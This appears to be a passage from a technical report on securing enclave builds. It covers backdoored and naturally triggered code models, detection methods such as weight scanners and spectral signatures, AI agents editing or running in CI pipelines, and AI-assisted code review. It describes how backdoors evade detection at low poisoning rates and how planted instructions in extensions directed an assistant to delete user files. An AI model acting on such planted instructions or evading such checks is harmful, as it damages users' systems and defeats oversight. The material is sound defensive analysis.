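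A model's response to particular words can also look like a backdoor even if nobody has shown that anyone planted one. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported such a case in DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution or an organisation in a particular place. The descriptions had no bearing on the code. The researchers sent each combination five times, 30,250 prompts in total, and ran the published weights themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the answers.

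When the prompt didn't describe the code's intended use, 19% of the code had a severe vulnerability. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is true in relative terms, but the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points. This would be a very weak planted backdoor, with an attack success rate of 27% and a false trigger rate of 19%.

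The Tibet figure is also less certain than it looks. The model gave 250 answers for each description, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the baseline, if that also comes from 250 answers. If the answers were independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 3% of comparisons. Across 120 descriptions, a model with no bias would be expected to produce three or four such gaps.

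Several of the significant differences involved groups and places that the Chinese Communist Party regards as sensitive, which is harder to explain by chance. Code was also less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. In a follow-up, the researchers asked repeatedly for a complete web application for a Uyghur organisation, and every version had severe vulnerabilities. One had a working administration page that anyone could open without logging in. Requests for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much less serious ones.

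An AI judge scored the code, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored. Errors of this size would tend to hide a real difference unless the judge erred more often on politically sensitive prompts, and the sample is too small to rule that out.

CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. That association could then have affected unrelated work such as programming. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly in other areas.

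Another possible explanation is that training DeepSeek-R1 to refuse some requests also made it do worse work on similar ones it accepts, though CrowdStrike did not test this. The model declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its visible reasoning contained a full plan for the program before it refused. Running the same prompts on a version from before its political training would help distinguish these explanations from a deliberate backdoor.

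Tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder reported in October 2026 raise the same question about a different model. CrowdStrike recommends testing an assistant in the setting where it will work instead of relying on general benchmarks. This is sensible because a company's standing instructions to its assistant often include the company's name and business, which general benchmarks leave out.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

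Normal training on clean data can also leave a model with something that works like a trigger, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call a natural backdoor in *Securing Code Understanding*. For example, if nearly all the functions containing a certain variable name in a bug-detection training set are bug-free, the model may learn to treat that name as a sign of good code and pass a faulty function that contains it.

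Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. They used trigger inversion, which searches for a short piece of text that pushes the model towards one chosen answer on many inputs. Natural backdoors were common in the six models tested, which were StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-3.5 and three smaller, older models.

Natural backdoors had weaker effects than planted ones, but were harder to separate from normal behaviour because the model's internal representations of inputs with a natural trigger were mixed in with those of clean inputs. Biased datasets were partly responsible, while the details of the training procedure made little difference. Natural backdoors could also carry over between models that shared a dataset or an architecture, or from one model to another trained on its answers.

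It is debatable whether "backdoor" is the right word, because researchers have long known that a deliberate search, such as trigger inversion, can find inputs that fool a clean model. Chen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are different because their triggers come from real patterns in the training data, so a user can set one off by accident. Of the study's four tasks (finding defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it), only repair involves writing code, so the study is better evidence about models that judge code than about models that write a new function from a request.

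Natural backdoors complicate any investigation of a suspicious model. These are texts that reliably change the behaviour of a model nobody has tampered with, so finding such a text does not prove an attack. Chen and colleagues found that once they had identified a natural backdoor, making the model unlearn it after training was effective. The other kinds of defence they tried did not work consistently.

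### Scanning a model's weights

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors planted in models without being given the trigger or its effect. It uses three differences between backdoored and clean models.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. When the scanner prompts such a model with only the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model often produces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then has far fewer candidate triggers to check.

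A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each part of the text affects the next word. In a backdoored model, the parts of the trigger attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. If the backdoor always produces the same sentence, the output also becomes unusually predictable.

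Finally, part of a trigger, or a damaged version of it, often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't have to reconstruct the exact text. It extracts memorised text, picks out recurring pieces, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. This requires only running the model, with no further training.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports tests of Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor had a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote vulnerable code after a trigger, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Microsoft says this kind of backdoor is harder for the scanner because the output varies, so the method is weakest on the kind that matters most for enclave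 code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)¹³, and this is still 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for anyone scanning a public collection. Suppose that 10 models in a collection of 10,000 have a fixed-output backdoor, and that the scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

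False alarms matter less to a company choosing one model for its loader project, since it can pick a different model. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (12%), so a clean scan would make such a backdoor roughly eight times less likely if the company's model is like the ones tested. Six models are too few to give a similar figure for insecure code.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, nearly 50 times as many as the largest of them, and nobody has published results from the scanner on a model of that size. According to AI News, the scanner also can't repair a model, so a company whose model tests positive would normally have to discard it.

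The reliance on memorisation may be a weakness. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked training examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of them. Their alternative method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity, the numbers it computes at each layer, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a new prompt, x, and add up the differences that remain:

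score(x) = sum over layers of ‖clean model's activity − suspect's activity‖

Ordinary prompts should get low scores because the clean model has learned to imitate the suspect model on similar text. It was not trained on any examples of the hidden behaviour, so prompts near the trigger should get high scores. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues to the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, none of which had a backdoor for writing vulnerable code. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how close to the top the relevant groups came. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest result was for a model built to imitate the fixed-sentence version of *Sleeper Agents*.

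The method also ranked politically sensitive prompts well above chance in an ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which researchers had already studied for censorship. This helps a defender who wants to know about any hidden behaviour, but the defender can't tell from a high score who caused the behaviour. DeepSeek-R1's response to political terms would be an interesting test.

Other detectors monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a backdoored model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. On the models tested, the classifiers scored a triggered case higher than a clean one more than 99% of the time. They might not work on a different kind of model or against an attacker who had prepared for them.

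Scanning the weights also misses attacks that don't change them. In September 2026, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues reported in *AKRASIA* that tampering with prompts alone can make current reasoning models behave as though they had a backdoor.

### Searching the training data with spectral signatures

A company that trains or adapts its own model can look for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger. The most widely used method for code models, spectral signatures, came from research on image recognition. It relies on the poisoned examples sharing a feature that the model has learned to detect.

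Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the procedure. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the model's internal representation of each example, a long list of numbers written R(xⱼ) for example j. The next step is to subtract the average representation, R̄, and find the direction, v, along which the examples differ most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

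τⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − R̄) · v)²

An example's score is high if it lies far from the average along that direction. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model on the rest.

The method works when there is enough poison to determine the direction v. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and a share ε of the data is poisoned and lies at a distance of 10 from the clean examples. The poison then adds about ε(1 − ε) × 10² to the variance along its direction. If 5% of the data is poisoned, this is 4.75, far more than the ordinary variance, so v will point towards the poison. If 0.004% is poisoned, it is only 0.004, and v will reflect some ordinary difference between programs instead.

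This probably explains a result from Wang and colleagues. They planted a working backdoor in a model that summarises code using 20 poisoned examples among 454,451, or about 0.004%, and spectral signatures detected none of them. As in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered as well as their share, so an attacker can succeed with a share too small for this defence to detect.

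Le and colleagues found that poor settings are another reason for disappointing clean-up results. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios they tested, other settings worked better than the usual ones, which mostly came from earlier work. In those scenarios, the better settings lowered the attack success rate after clean-up by an average of 42 percentage points. In one scenario with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded every time after a clean-up with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones.

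These gains don't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because Le and colleagues poisoned at least 1% of the data, more than 200 times the share in the failed case. Le and colleagues also found no settings that were best for every attack. Their tests deleted 10% or 15% of the data, but a defender has to choose how much to delete without knowing how much is poisoned. The share of poisoned examples deleted was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor still worked, probably because a few remaining examples can be enough to preserve it.

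### Models available only through an API

Many companies use an assistant whose developer keeps the weights private, so they can only send prompts through an API and get back text. They can't check such a model for a backdoor with Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files, or with spectral signatures, which need the training data and the model's internal representations.

The customer can still test the model's behaviour, but this works poorly when the trigger is unknown. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, the chance that 10,000 test requests all miss it is

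(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

and one vulnerable answer among thousands would look like an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike could find a pattern in DeepSeek-R1 because the researchers had guessed which subjects to try. That approach works through an API too, but it covers only the subjects that the testers think of.

The developer of a closed model can run these scans or give outside evaluators enough access to do so. The customer then has to trust that the scanned model is the one answering its requests. Remote attestation could help if the developer ran the model in an enclave and included a hash of the weights in the measurement. The customer could then confirm that the weights had not changed since the scans, but the scans could still have missed a backdoor.

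## AI-written build files and assistants with access to the build

A model with no backdoor can still weaken an enclave program without changing its source code. The build pipeline turns that source into the image that the hardware measures, and coding agents now edit the pipeline's files and run inside it.

A workflow file lists the steps the pipeline runs and the events that start them. A container recipe, such as a Dockerfile, lists the operating system and packages that go into an image. Compiler settings control how the compiler optimises a program and which safety checks it leaves in. Together these files determine what the enclave contains, and therefore its measurement.

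In C, for example, programmers often write a check as an assertion, which stops the program if some condition is false. One common compiler setting removes every assertion to make the program faster. Suppose the loader's parser uses an assertion to check the length of incoming data, and a developer asks an agent to speed the loader up. If the agent turns that setting on, reviewers still see the check in the source, but the program in the enclave no longer has it. The measurement changes with every release, so a new measurement alone would not reveal that the check is gone.

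### Who reads build files

People read build files less closely than program code. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) analysed 502,931 sets of changes, which came from the open-source projects Eclipse and Qt, according to a summary on the website Never Work in Theory (2023). Reviewers were less than half as likely to discuss a change to a build file as a change to application code, but when they did comment, they were more likely to point out a defect. This may mean that build files have plenty of defects to find, or that reviewers comment on them only when something is plainly wrong.

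Developers' lack of interest in and understanding of build systems was a major obstacle to better review. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?* adds that automated quality checks rarely cover build files and that a change to one often has effects far from the lines a reviewer sees.

In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program's source code isn't enough to know what the program does. He described a C compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password while compiling it. The compiler also recognised its own source code and added both tricks to any new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source, and the compiled compiler would still add them to each new version. A coding assistant can also add code that nobody asked for, but that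 code normally ends up in source files that a person can read. An assistant with access to the build machine can change the program without changing its source, as Thompson's compiler did.

### How agents change build files

Agents edit pipeline files fairly rarely. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by October 2025. Pipeline files made up 7,817 of 711,923 file changes (1.1%), and 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests (about 7%) changed at least one pipeline file. The paper's abstract gives 3.25% of file changes, but that figure covers all YAML files, which also hold many other kinds of settings.

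People merged 67.8% of the pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.8% of the others. The automated runs that followed succeeded about equally often, 75.6% of the time with a pipeline change and 74.9% without. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. This is fair if "reliable" means that the pipeline runs, but a successful run is poor evidence of security. A workflow with more permissions than it needs will succeed at least as often as one with only the permissions it needs, because missing permissions never cause it to fail.

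Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, ran a static analyser on 945 build files before and after agents changed them in 387 pull requests. The analyser found no problems either time in 824 files, while 66 files got worse, 31 got better, and 24 kept the problems they had. Many of the changes were simple, such as a new version number, which left little room for mistakes.

The 66 files that got worse contained 364 new problems. The most common, with 97 cases, was a wildcard that tells the build tool to accept any version of a package. Another 19 were missing version numbers, so nearly a third of the problems let the build tool choose which version to use. This matters to an enclave team because it undoes dependency pinning, and the same source can produce a different program tomorrow. The analyser also found five passwords or keys written directly into build files. In the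 files that improved, agents had removed seven wildcards and three such credentials.

Developers merged 238 of the 387 pull requests (61%), usually without changes and as soon as the automated checks had passed. Some wrote only "LGTM", short for "looks good to me". Such quick approval is reasonable for an update to a version number, and the 61% covers all the pull requests, not only the flawed ones. GitHub Copilot introduced 226 of the 364 problems, across 266 files, while OpenAI's Codex introduced 53 across 326 files. The agents date from 2025, and Ghammam and Almukhtar did not compare their changes with human ones.

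Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, compared agents with people on files that define cloud machines, networks and access rights. Such a file could contain the key server's policy in the loader example. They matched 2,645 pairs of pull requests from a set of 349,156 dated January 2025 to May 2026. Each pair had one by an agent and one by a person, in the same repository at around the same time. Agents introduced a design problem in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%. The problems counted were ones that waste resources, such as oversized machines and logs that nobody deletes, so the result is only indirectly reassuring about security.

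Agents' pull requests were about four times larger than people's, so reviewers had more to read. Reviewers also seemed somewhat cautious about labelled agent work. For the same type of change in the same repository, they merged openly agent-made pull requests 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones. When developers submitted agent-assisted work under their own names, reviewers merged it about as often as human work for most types of change. Merge rates alone can't establish whether the labelled work was worse or the label made reviewers stricter.

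### Agents that run inside the pipeline

An agent can also be a step in the pipeline itself. For *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched about 196,000 active GitHub repositories in October 2026 for workflows in GitHub Actions, the site's pipeline service, that call or configure a coding agent. They found such workflows in the histories of 6,345 repositories, about 3% of the total. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old.

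Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that these agents review code in 38% of the current workflows, sort incoming bug reports and requests in 34%, and implement changes in only 6%. But even an agent that sorts bug reports runs with whatever credentials the workflow gives it. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains that unless a workflow restricts its access token, an attacker who gains control of one job may be able to push code, read secrets or change the repository's settings.

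Of the workflows that start when someone opens an issue or leaves a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them, but only 19% specify the token's permissions. The other 81% get their repository's default permissions, which may be narrow, so they aren't necessarily over-privileged. Only 24% of the ready-made agent components in these workflows were fixed to one exact version. Whoever controls one of the other components can change what it runs.

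*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports weaker protection. Only 21 of 1,033 reusable AI components check who is calling them. In 881 workflows, text from outsiders could reach an agent or its output in an unsafe way. Of these, 56 had an effective guard of their own and 335 got one from a component, so at least 490 had neither. Many relied on asking the agent to ignore malicious instructions. These results are compatible with the 85% from Ogenrwot and colleagues, who recorded whether a restriction was present but didn't test whether it worked. The 881 workflows also include only those where the researchers had already found an unsafe path.

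### Attacks through the assistant itself

An assistant installed as an editor extension usually has the same access to the machine as the developer. It can read the source code, passwords stored in the project and often the developer's cloud credentials. An enclave team that uses one must therefore trust the extension's publisher, the marketplace that distributes it and anyone who can replace the files there. A compiler has a similar position in the toolchain, but an extension may update itself every few days, which compilers seldom do.

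In July 2025, an attacker got malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The instructions directed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release and reported that a syntax error had stopped the instructions from running and that nothing in customers' systems had changed as a result.

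In a more elaborate case on 29 October 2026, an attacker placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours and that at most 5,000 users may have received it. Anthropic had not published it, and it never appeared in the public registry that supplies the marketplace. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access, which failed on most machines because it required administrator rights, but the extension still sent the attacker details about the machine.

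The attack began with recorded sessions of coding agents. Cursor had shared some of these with a supplier, which exposed the access key, and a few of the recordings contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's internal tools, and later reached the marketplace with another credential stolen from Cursor's internal data. An agent's session logs can therefore be as sensitive as the passwords it handles. Cursor's own app was not compromised because Cursor ships it from a separate code hosting system, which the attacker never reached, and no release signing keys leaked. An enclave team can also ship its releases from a separate code hosting system.

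On 8 September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group had warned about such attacks. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group described a criminal gang that had compromised packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. The gang used credentials stolen from build machines to publish versions that passed automated trust checks. It also collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. Google believes that faster development with assistants has probably reduced scrutiny of third-party packages. This is plausible, but Coker reports no measurement of it.

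None of these reports mentions an enclave. In both extension cases, the attackers' errors did much to limit the damage, so the outcomes are weak evidence of how well developers' defences would work against a more careful attacker.

### What each build control proves

A build takes a set of inputs and produces a program, which the hardware then hashes:

program = build(source, packages, settings, tools)

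measurement = hash(program)

Engineers have several ways to protect this process, and each one supports a different claim about it.

For a **hermetic build**, the team lists every input with its exact version and hash. The build system fetches those inputs, cuts off the network and runs the build in a sandbox that contains nothing else. This shows that the program depended only on the listed inputs, and it stops an agent in the pipeline from downloading anything during the build. A container alone doesn't make a build hermetic. One developer told Wilde and colleagues that an install command inside Docker will fetch whatever version is current.

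The same inputs can produce different builds, because compilers may write the time or a folder name into the program. In a **reproducible build**, the team removes these differences so that a second party can repeat the build and compare the measurements. A match shows that these inputs produce this measurement, so nobody added anything to the official image on the original build machine. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that the second party needs the complete toolchain, a deterministic environment and about as much computing power as the original build.

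Ten of the 115 enclave deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined were reproducible, three of them only with the developers' help. Eighty-eight lacked published source code, a published reference to compare against, or both. Many obstacles were mundane. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework failed to match until its developers supplied the name of the folder they had built it in. Two other projects generated a new certificate during every build, and the certificate was part of the measurement.

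Tools such as Nix, Bazel and Yocto, which make developers specify their inputs, seem to help make builds reproducible. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used these tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that named no build system. Teams that choose these tools probably cared about reproducibility already, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. At one company, a single employee made the build reproducible in five to six weeks, which is a reasonable amount of work for a program that guards model weights.

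**Signed provenance** is a record, signed by the build service, of the source revision, the build instructions and the hash of the resulting program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework that began at Google, defines levels of provenance. Build level 1 requires a record, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds and keep the signing key away from the build steps. Level 3 matters most when an AI agent runs as a build step, because it prevents the agent from signing a false record. The signature proves that the record came from a particular build service. An attacker who controls that service, or steals credentials to start builds there, can still get a valid signature.

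A **public log of released measurements** addresses a different trick, in which a company or rogue employee gives one target a special image that nobody else sees. The log is append-only, so anyone who monitors it can detect an attempt to delete or alter an entry. Key servers and users refuse any measurement that isn't in the log, so any release they accept was visible to everyone watching the log. Wilde and colleagues recommend a service of this kind that tracks where enclave code came from. The log prevents nothing if nobody watches it, and an outsider who sees a new hash for a closed-source loader learns only that a release took place.

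A company that guards model weights may not want to publish the loader's source, so outsiders can't rebuild it. A **build inside an enclave** offers them something in its place. The builder hashes the source and settings, compiles the program and has the hardware sign the result. In the version by Imamura, the signed data are

(hash of source, hash of build settings, measurement of program)

and they certify that this source, under some build settings with this hash, gives a program with this measurement. A verifier sees neither the source nor the settings. In the assertion example, the hash of the settings would change, but the verifier couldn't tell what the change did.

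According to *Kettle* (2026), reproducible builds require someone to repeat the work, while builds inside enclaves replace that repetition with trust in the hardware. The paper also discusses an earlier design that records the hash of the source before the build starts and then treats the build process as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution when an agent may have written the build scripts. Checking one builder carefully is less work than rebuilding every release, but people still have to trust that builder, so Imamura requires its code to be open and reproducible, or its binaries to be public.

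None of these methods reliably catches Thompson's compiler. If two teams rebuild the loader with the same corrupted compiler, they get the same corrupted program. Compiling the loader with a second compiler doesn't settle the matter either, because two honest compilers normally turn the same source into different bytes. **Diverse double-compiling**, which David A. Wheeler set out in a 2009 dissertation, avoids this by testing the compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T an independent compiler. The tester computes

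c₁ = T(s)

c₂ = c₁(s)

and compares c₂ with the result of compiling s with A. The intermediate compiler c₁ has different bytes from A, since T produced it, but if both are honest they follow the same source and behave identically. Given the same input, they should therefore produce the same output, bit for bit. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, unless T contains the same trick. A mismatch may mean tampering, or only a build that isn't deterministic.

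The test depends on T having a separate origin. Coding agents could make a second compiler much easier to write, but the check would be weaker if the same model had helped write both compilers, particularly if someone had poisoned that model.

### When the flaw is already in the approved source

In the earlier example, an agent wrote a parser that trusts a length supplied by the host, a reviewer approved it, and it is now in the loader's main branch. The company then applies every control.

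The build machine uses only the listed inputs and has no network connection. A second team builds the same revision on its own machine and gets the same measurement. The build service signs an accurate record, and the measurement goes into the log. An enclave repeats the build, and the hardware signs a statement that links the source's hash to the measurement. The compiler passes its test against an independent compiler. The key server adds the measurement to its policy and releases the key for the weights to the loader, which a malicious host can now attack with one malformed file.

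Every check gave a correct result, because the controls compare the image with the approved source and the flaw is in that source. Further rebuilds only add evidence that the image contains exactly this parser. The assertion example also passes, because the compiler settings are among the listed inputs. Code review has to catch both flaws, and the reviewer has to open the build file to find the second.

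Whether a rebuild exposes an attack therefore depends on when the attack takes place. If a malicious extension alters the parser on a developer's workstation and the reviewer misses the change, the altered code becomes part of the approved source, and every machine will build the same image from it. If the extension alters the image on the build machine after approval, a rebuild on a second machine will expose the change. The second machine should not have the same assistant installed, since a compromised extension could make the same change on both.

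The controls are still useful once someone finds the flaw. Signed provenance lets the company identify every image it built from the faulty parser, and the log shows which of those images the company released. The company can then remove all of them from the key server's policy.

The table shows how the controls apply to the four ways bad code can arrive through an assistant. Most of the controls address tampering during the build, which is covered in the last column.

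| Control | Invented packages | Honest mistakes | Poisoned training data | Backdoored models | Tampering during the build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermetic build | Blocks unlisted packages but accepts listed ones | No help | Stops a poisoned agent from downloading code mid-build | Stops a backdoored agent from downloading code mid-build | Limits what an intruder can bring in |
| Reproducible build | No help once the package is a listed input | No help | Exposes an agent's changes to the image, not to the source | Exposes an agent's changes to the image, not to the source | Exposes it if a clean machine repeats the build |
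| Signed provenance | Helps trace affected images later | Helps trace affected images later | Helps trace affected images later | Helps trace affected images later | Exposes images from an unapproved build service |
| Public measurement log | Lists the releases to withdraw | Lists the releases to withdraw | Lists the releases to withdraw | Lists the releases to withdraw | Exposes a secret release if someone watches the log |
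| Build inside an enclave | No help | No help | Keeps an agent on the host from altering the build | Keeps an agent on the host from altering the build | Keeps the host's operator and software out |
| Diverse double-compiling | No help | No help | Helps only if an agent altered the compiler's binary | Helps only if an agent altered the compiler's binary | Exposes a compiler that doesn't match its source |

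## AI as reviewer of security-critical code

Reviewers, some of them AI models, are left to find flaws in the approved source. They do three kinds of work. In an audit, the reviewer searches existing code for accidental flaws. In change review, the reviewer decides whether to accept a proposed change, usually after reading its author's description. The third task is to recognise a vulnerability that someone planted and disguised as a mistake or routine maintenance.

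A model that audits code well may still be bad at catching flaws planted on purpose. Accidental flaws often follow familiar patterns, and an audit is worthwhile even if it finds only some of them. Someone who plants a flaw can choose its form and place, can attach a reassuring explanation, and needs only one flaw to get through. But the reviewer doesn't have to recognise malice to stop a planted flaw, since rejecting the change as an ordinary bug also keeps it out of the code. Recognising intent matters afterwards, when the company decides whether to look into the author's other changes.

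### Google's audit of Intel TDX

The strongest published case of AI helping to review enclave code is Google's audit of version 1.5 of Intel's TDX Module, the firmware that separates protected virtual machines from their host. Swidowski and colleagues published it in February 2026 after five months of work with Intel. Intel had added 34,862 lines since version 1.0 to support features such as live migration, which moves a running protected machine to another computer. The researchers combined manual review with tools they wrote, conventional code analysers and Google's AI products Gemini and NotebookLM.

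They found five vulnerabilities, all of which Intel has fixed. Valamehr counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

The worst vulnerability let a malicious host take over a protected machine. One function in the module imports a migrating machine's settings, and another sets up a new machine. Each checked its own inputs, but a host that interrupted the first to call the second could leave the migrating machine marked as open to debugging, which gave the host access to all of that machine's memory. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* quotes Google's explanation that the attack works after a machine has passed attestation, when its secrets are already in memory. Google had never enabled live migration for its customers.

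| Vulnerability | Severity, out of 10 | Credit in the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Host can make a migrating machine debuggable and read all of it | 7.9 | No model credited |
| Host can read up to 8 KB of the module's memory with malformed migration data | 4.4 | No model credited |
| Protected machine can leak the module's memory through speculative execution | 4.1 | Gemini's search |
| Host can do the same through an uninitialised pointer | 4.1 | Gemini's search, with a related clue from conventional analysis |
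| Host can do the same while attaching a helper machine | 4.1 | Gemini's search |

The last three are Spectre flaws. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check and keeps working before the check has finished. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker who measures them can learn secret data. Swidowski and colleagues write that Gemini's search for Spectre flaws led to three official vulnerability numbers. They don't list the numbers there, but they presumably mean these three, since the other two vulnerabilities are of a different type.

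For this search, the researchers gave Gemini a description of the vulnerable pattern and had it check 97 of the module's functions one at a time, with the relevant code and part of the specification. Each function took about three minutes, and the whole search took about five hours. It produced about 200 reports, almost half of which were duplicates. Many of the others concerned memory that the attacker could already read, or loops that would be hard to exploit.

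People needed about three days to cut the 200 reports to 16 distinct code patterns. Intel had already fixed nine of these, two would be exploitable only on different hardware, and five were new. If about 100 reports remained after duplicates were removed, roughly one in seven described a real flaw, old or new, and one in twenty described a new one. That is a good result for three days of expert time, but a team that acted on every report without checking it would have wasted most of its effort.

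The researchers also had Gemini look for memory corruption and logic errors, and checking its reports was the main bottleneck. Many of the wrong reports made mistakes that a human reviewer might also make, so they took time to dismiss. Others made cruder mistakes, such as overlooking a check on the line before an array access. Gemini rarely changed its verdict within a conversation, so the researchers had a fresh session check each report before a person read it.

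Gemini's reports also often got the threat model wrong. In TDX the host is the attacker, so a function that lets the host damage its own memory is uninteresting, but Gemini reported such functions as vulnerabilities. An assistant makes the same error when it writes enclave code that trusts the host. The module's source was also slightly too long for Gemini 2.5 Pro to process at once, though newer models may handle it better.

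The researchers deserve most of the credit for the rest. They noticed that Intel had corrected a small error in one hand-written assembly routine, suspected that similar routines had the same error, and used Gemini alongside manual checks to find them. They used NotebookLM only to search the manuals and source code. Gemini may have helped with the two most severe vulnerabilities, since the researchers say it narrowed down their analysis in several cases, but they don't credit it in their account of either flaw.

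The second of those two is very close to the parser flaw in the loader example. Experienced firmware engineers at Intel wrote the module to keep the host out. When it parsed data supplied by the host, its count of the remaining bytes could drop below zero and wrap round to a huge number.

This audit can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws are still in the module. As far as anyone has reported, all the flaws it found were accidental.

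### Flaws that human reviewers missed

Later models have found serious flaws in code that people had already examined for years. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. A count of discoveries, like the one for TDX, shows that a model adds something to human work, but researchers need code whose flaws they already know to measure how much the model misses.

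Sashiko is an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, which contains a large amount of security-critical code. Its developers tested it on the changes that had introduced about 1,000 recently fixed bugs, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it found 53.6% of them. Human reviewers had let all of these bugs into the kernel, and the developers suggest that this makes Sashiko better than human reviewers in some sense. But the test couldn't have shown that human reviewers were better, because it left out every bug they had caught, some of which Sashiko might have missed.

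The result shows that Sashiko would be a useful addition to human review. Sashiko also benefits enclave teams that don't use AI themselves but include a Linux kernel in their image.

False alarms are more contentious. Sashiko's developers estimate the false-alarm rate to be within 20%, based on limited manual checks, and consider most of those cases debatable. *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that in the spring of 2026 Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft engineer who works on Linux, reports that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% and that Stoakes pointed out this was per review, not per comment.

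The difference can be large. Suppose every review has three comments, each of which is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If 60% of reviews contain at least one correct comment, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.60, so p ≈ 0.26

and about three-quarters of the comments are wrong. The three comments are an assumption, so this isn't an estimate of Sashiko's accuracy, but it explains how one person can find the tool valuable while another finds it exhausting. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, a mailing-list thread, a maintainer writes that the false-alarm rate needs to come down, and the author of the Sashiko announcement asks for a set of vetted, correct changes that would help to measure it. Such a set would be more useful than another count of bugs found.

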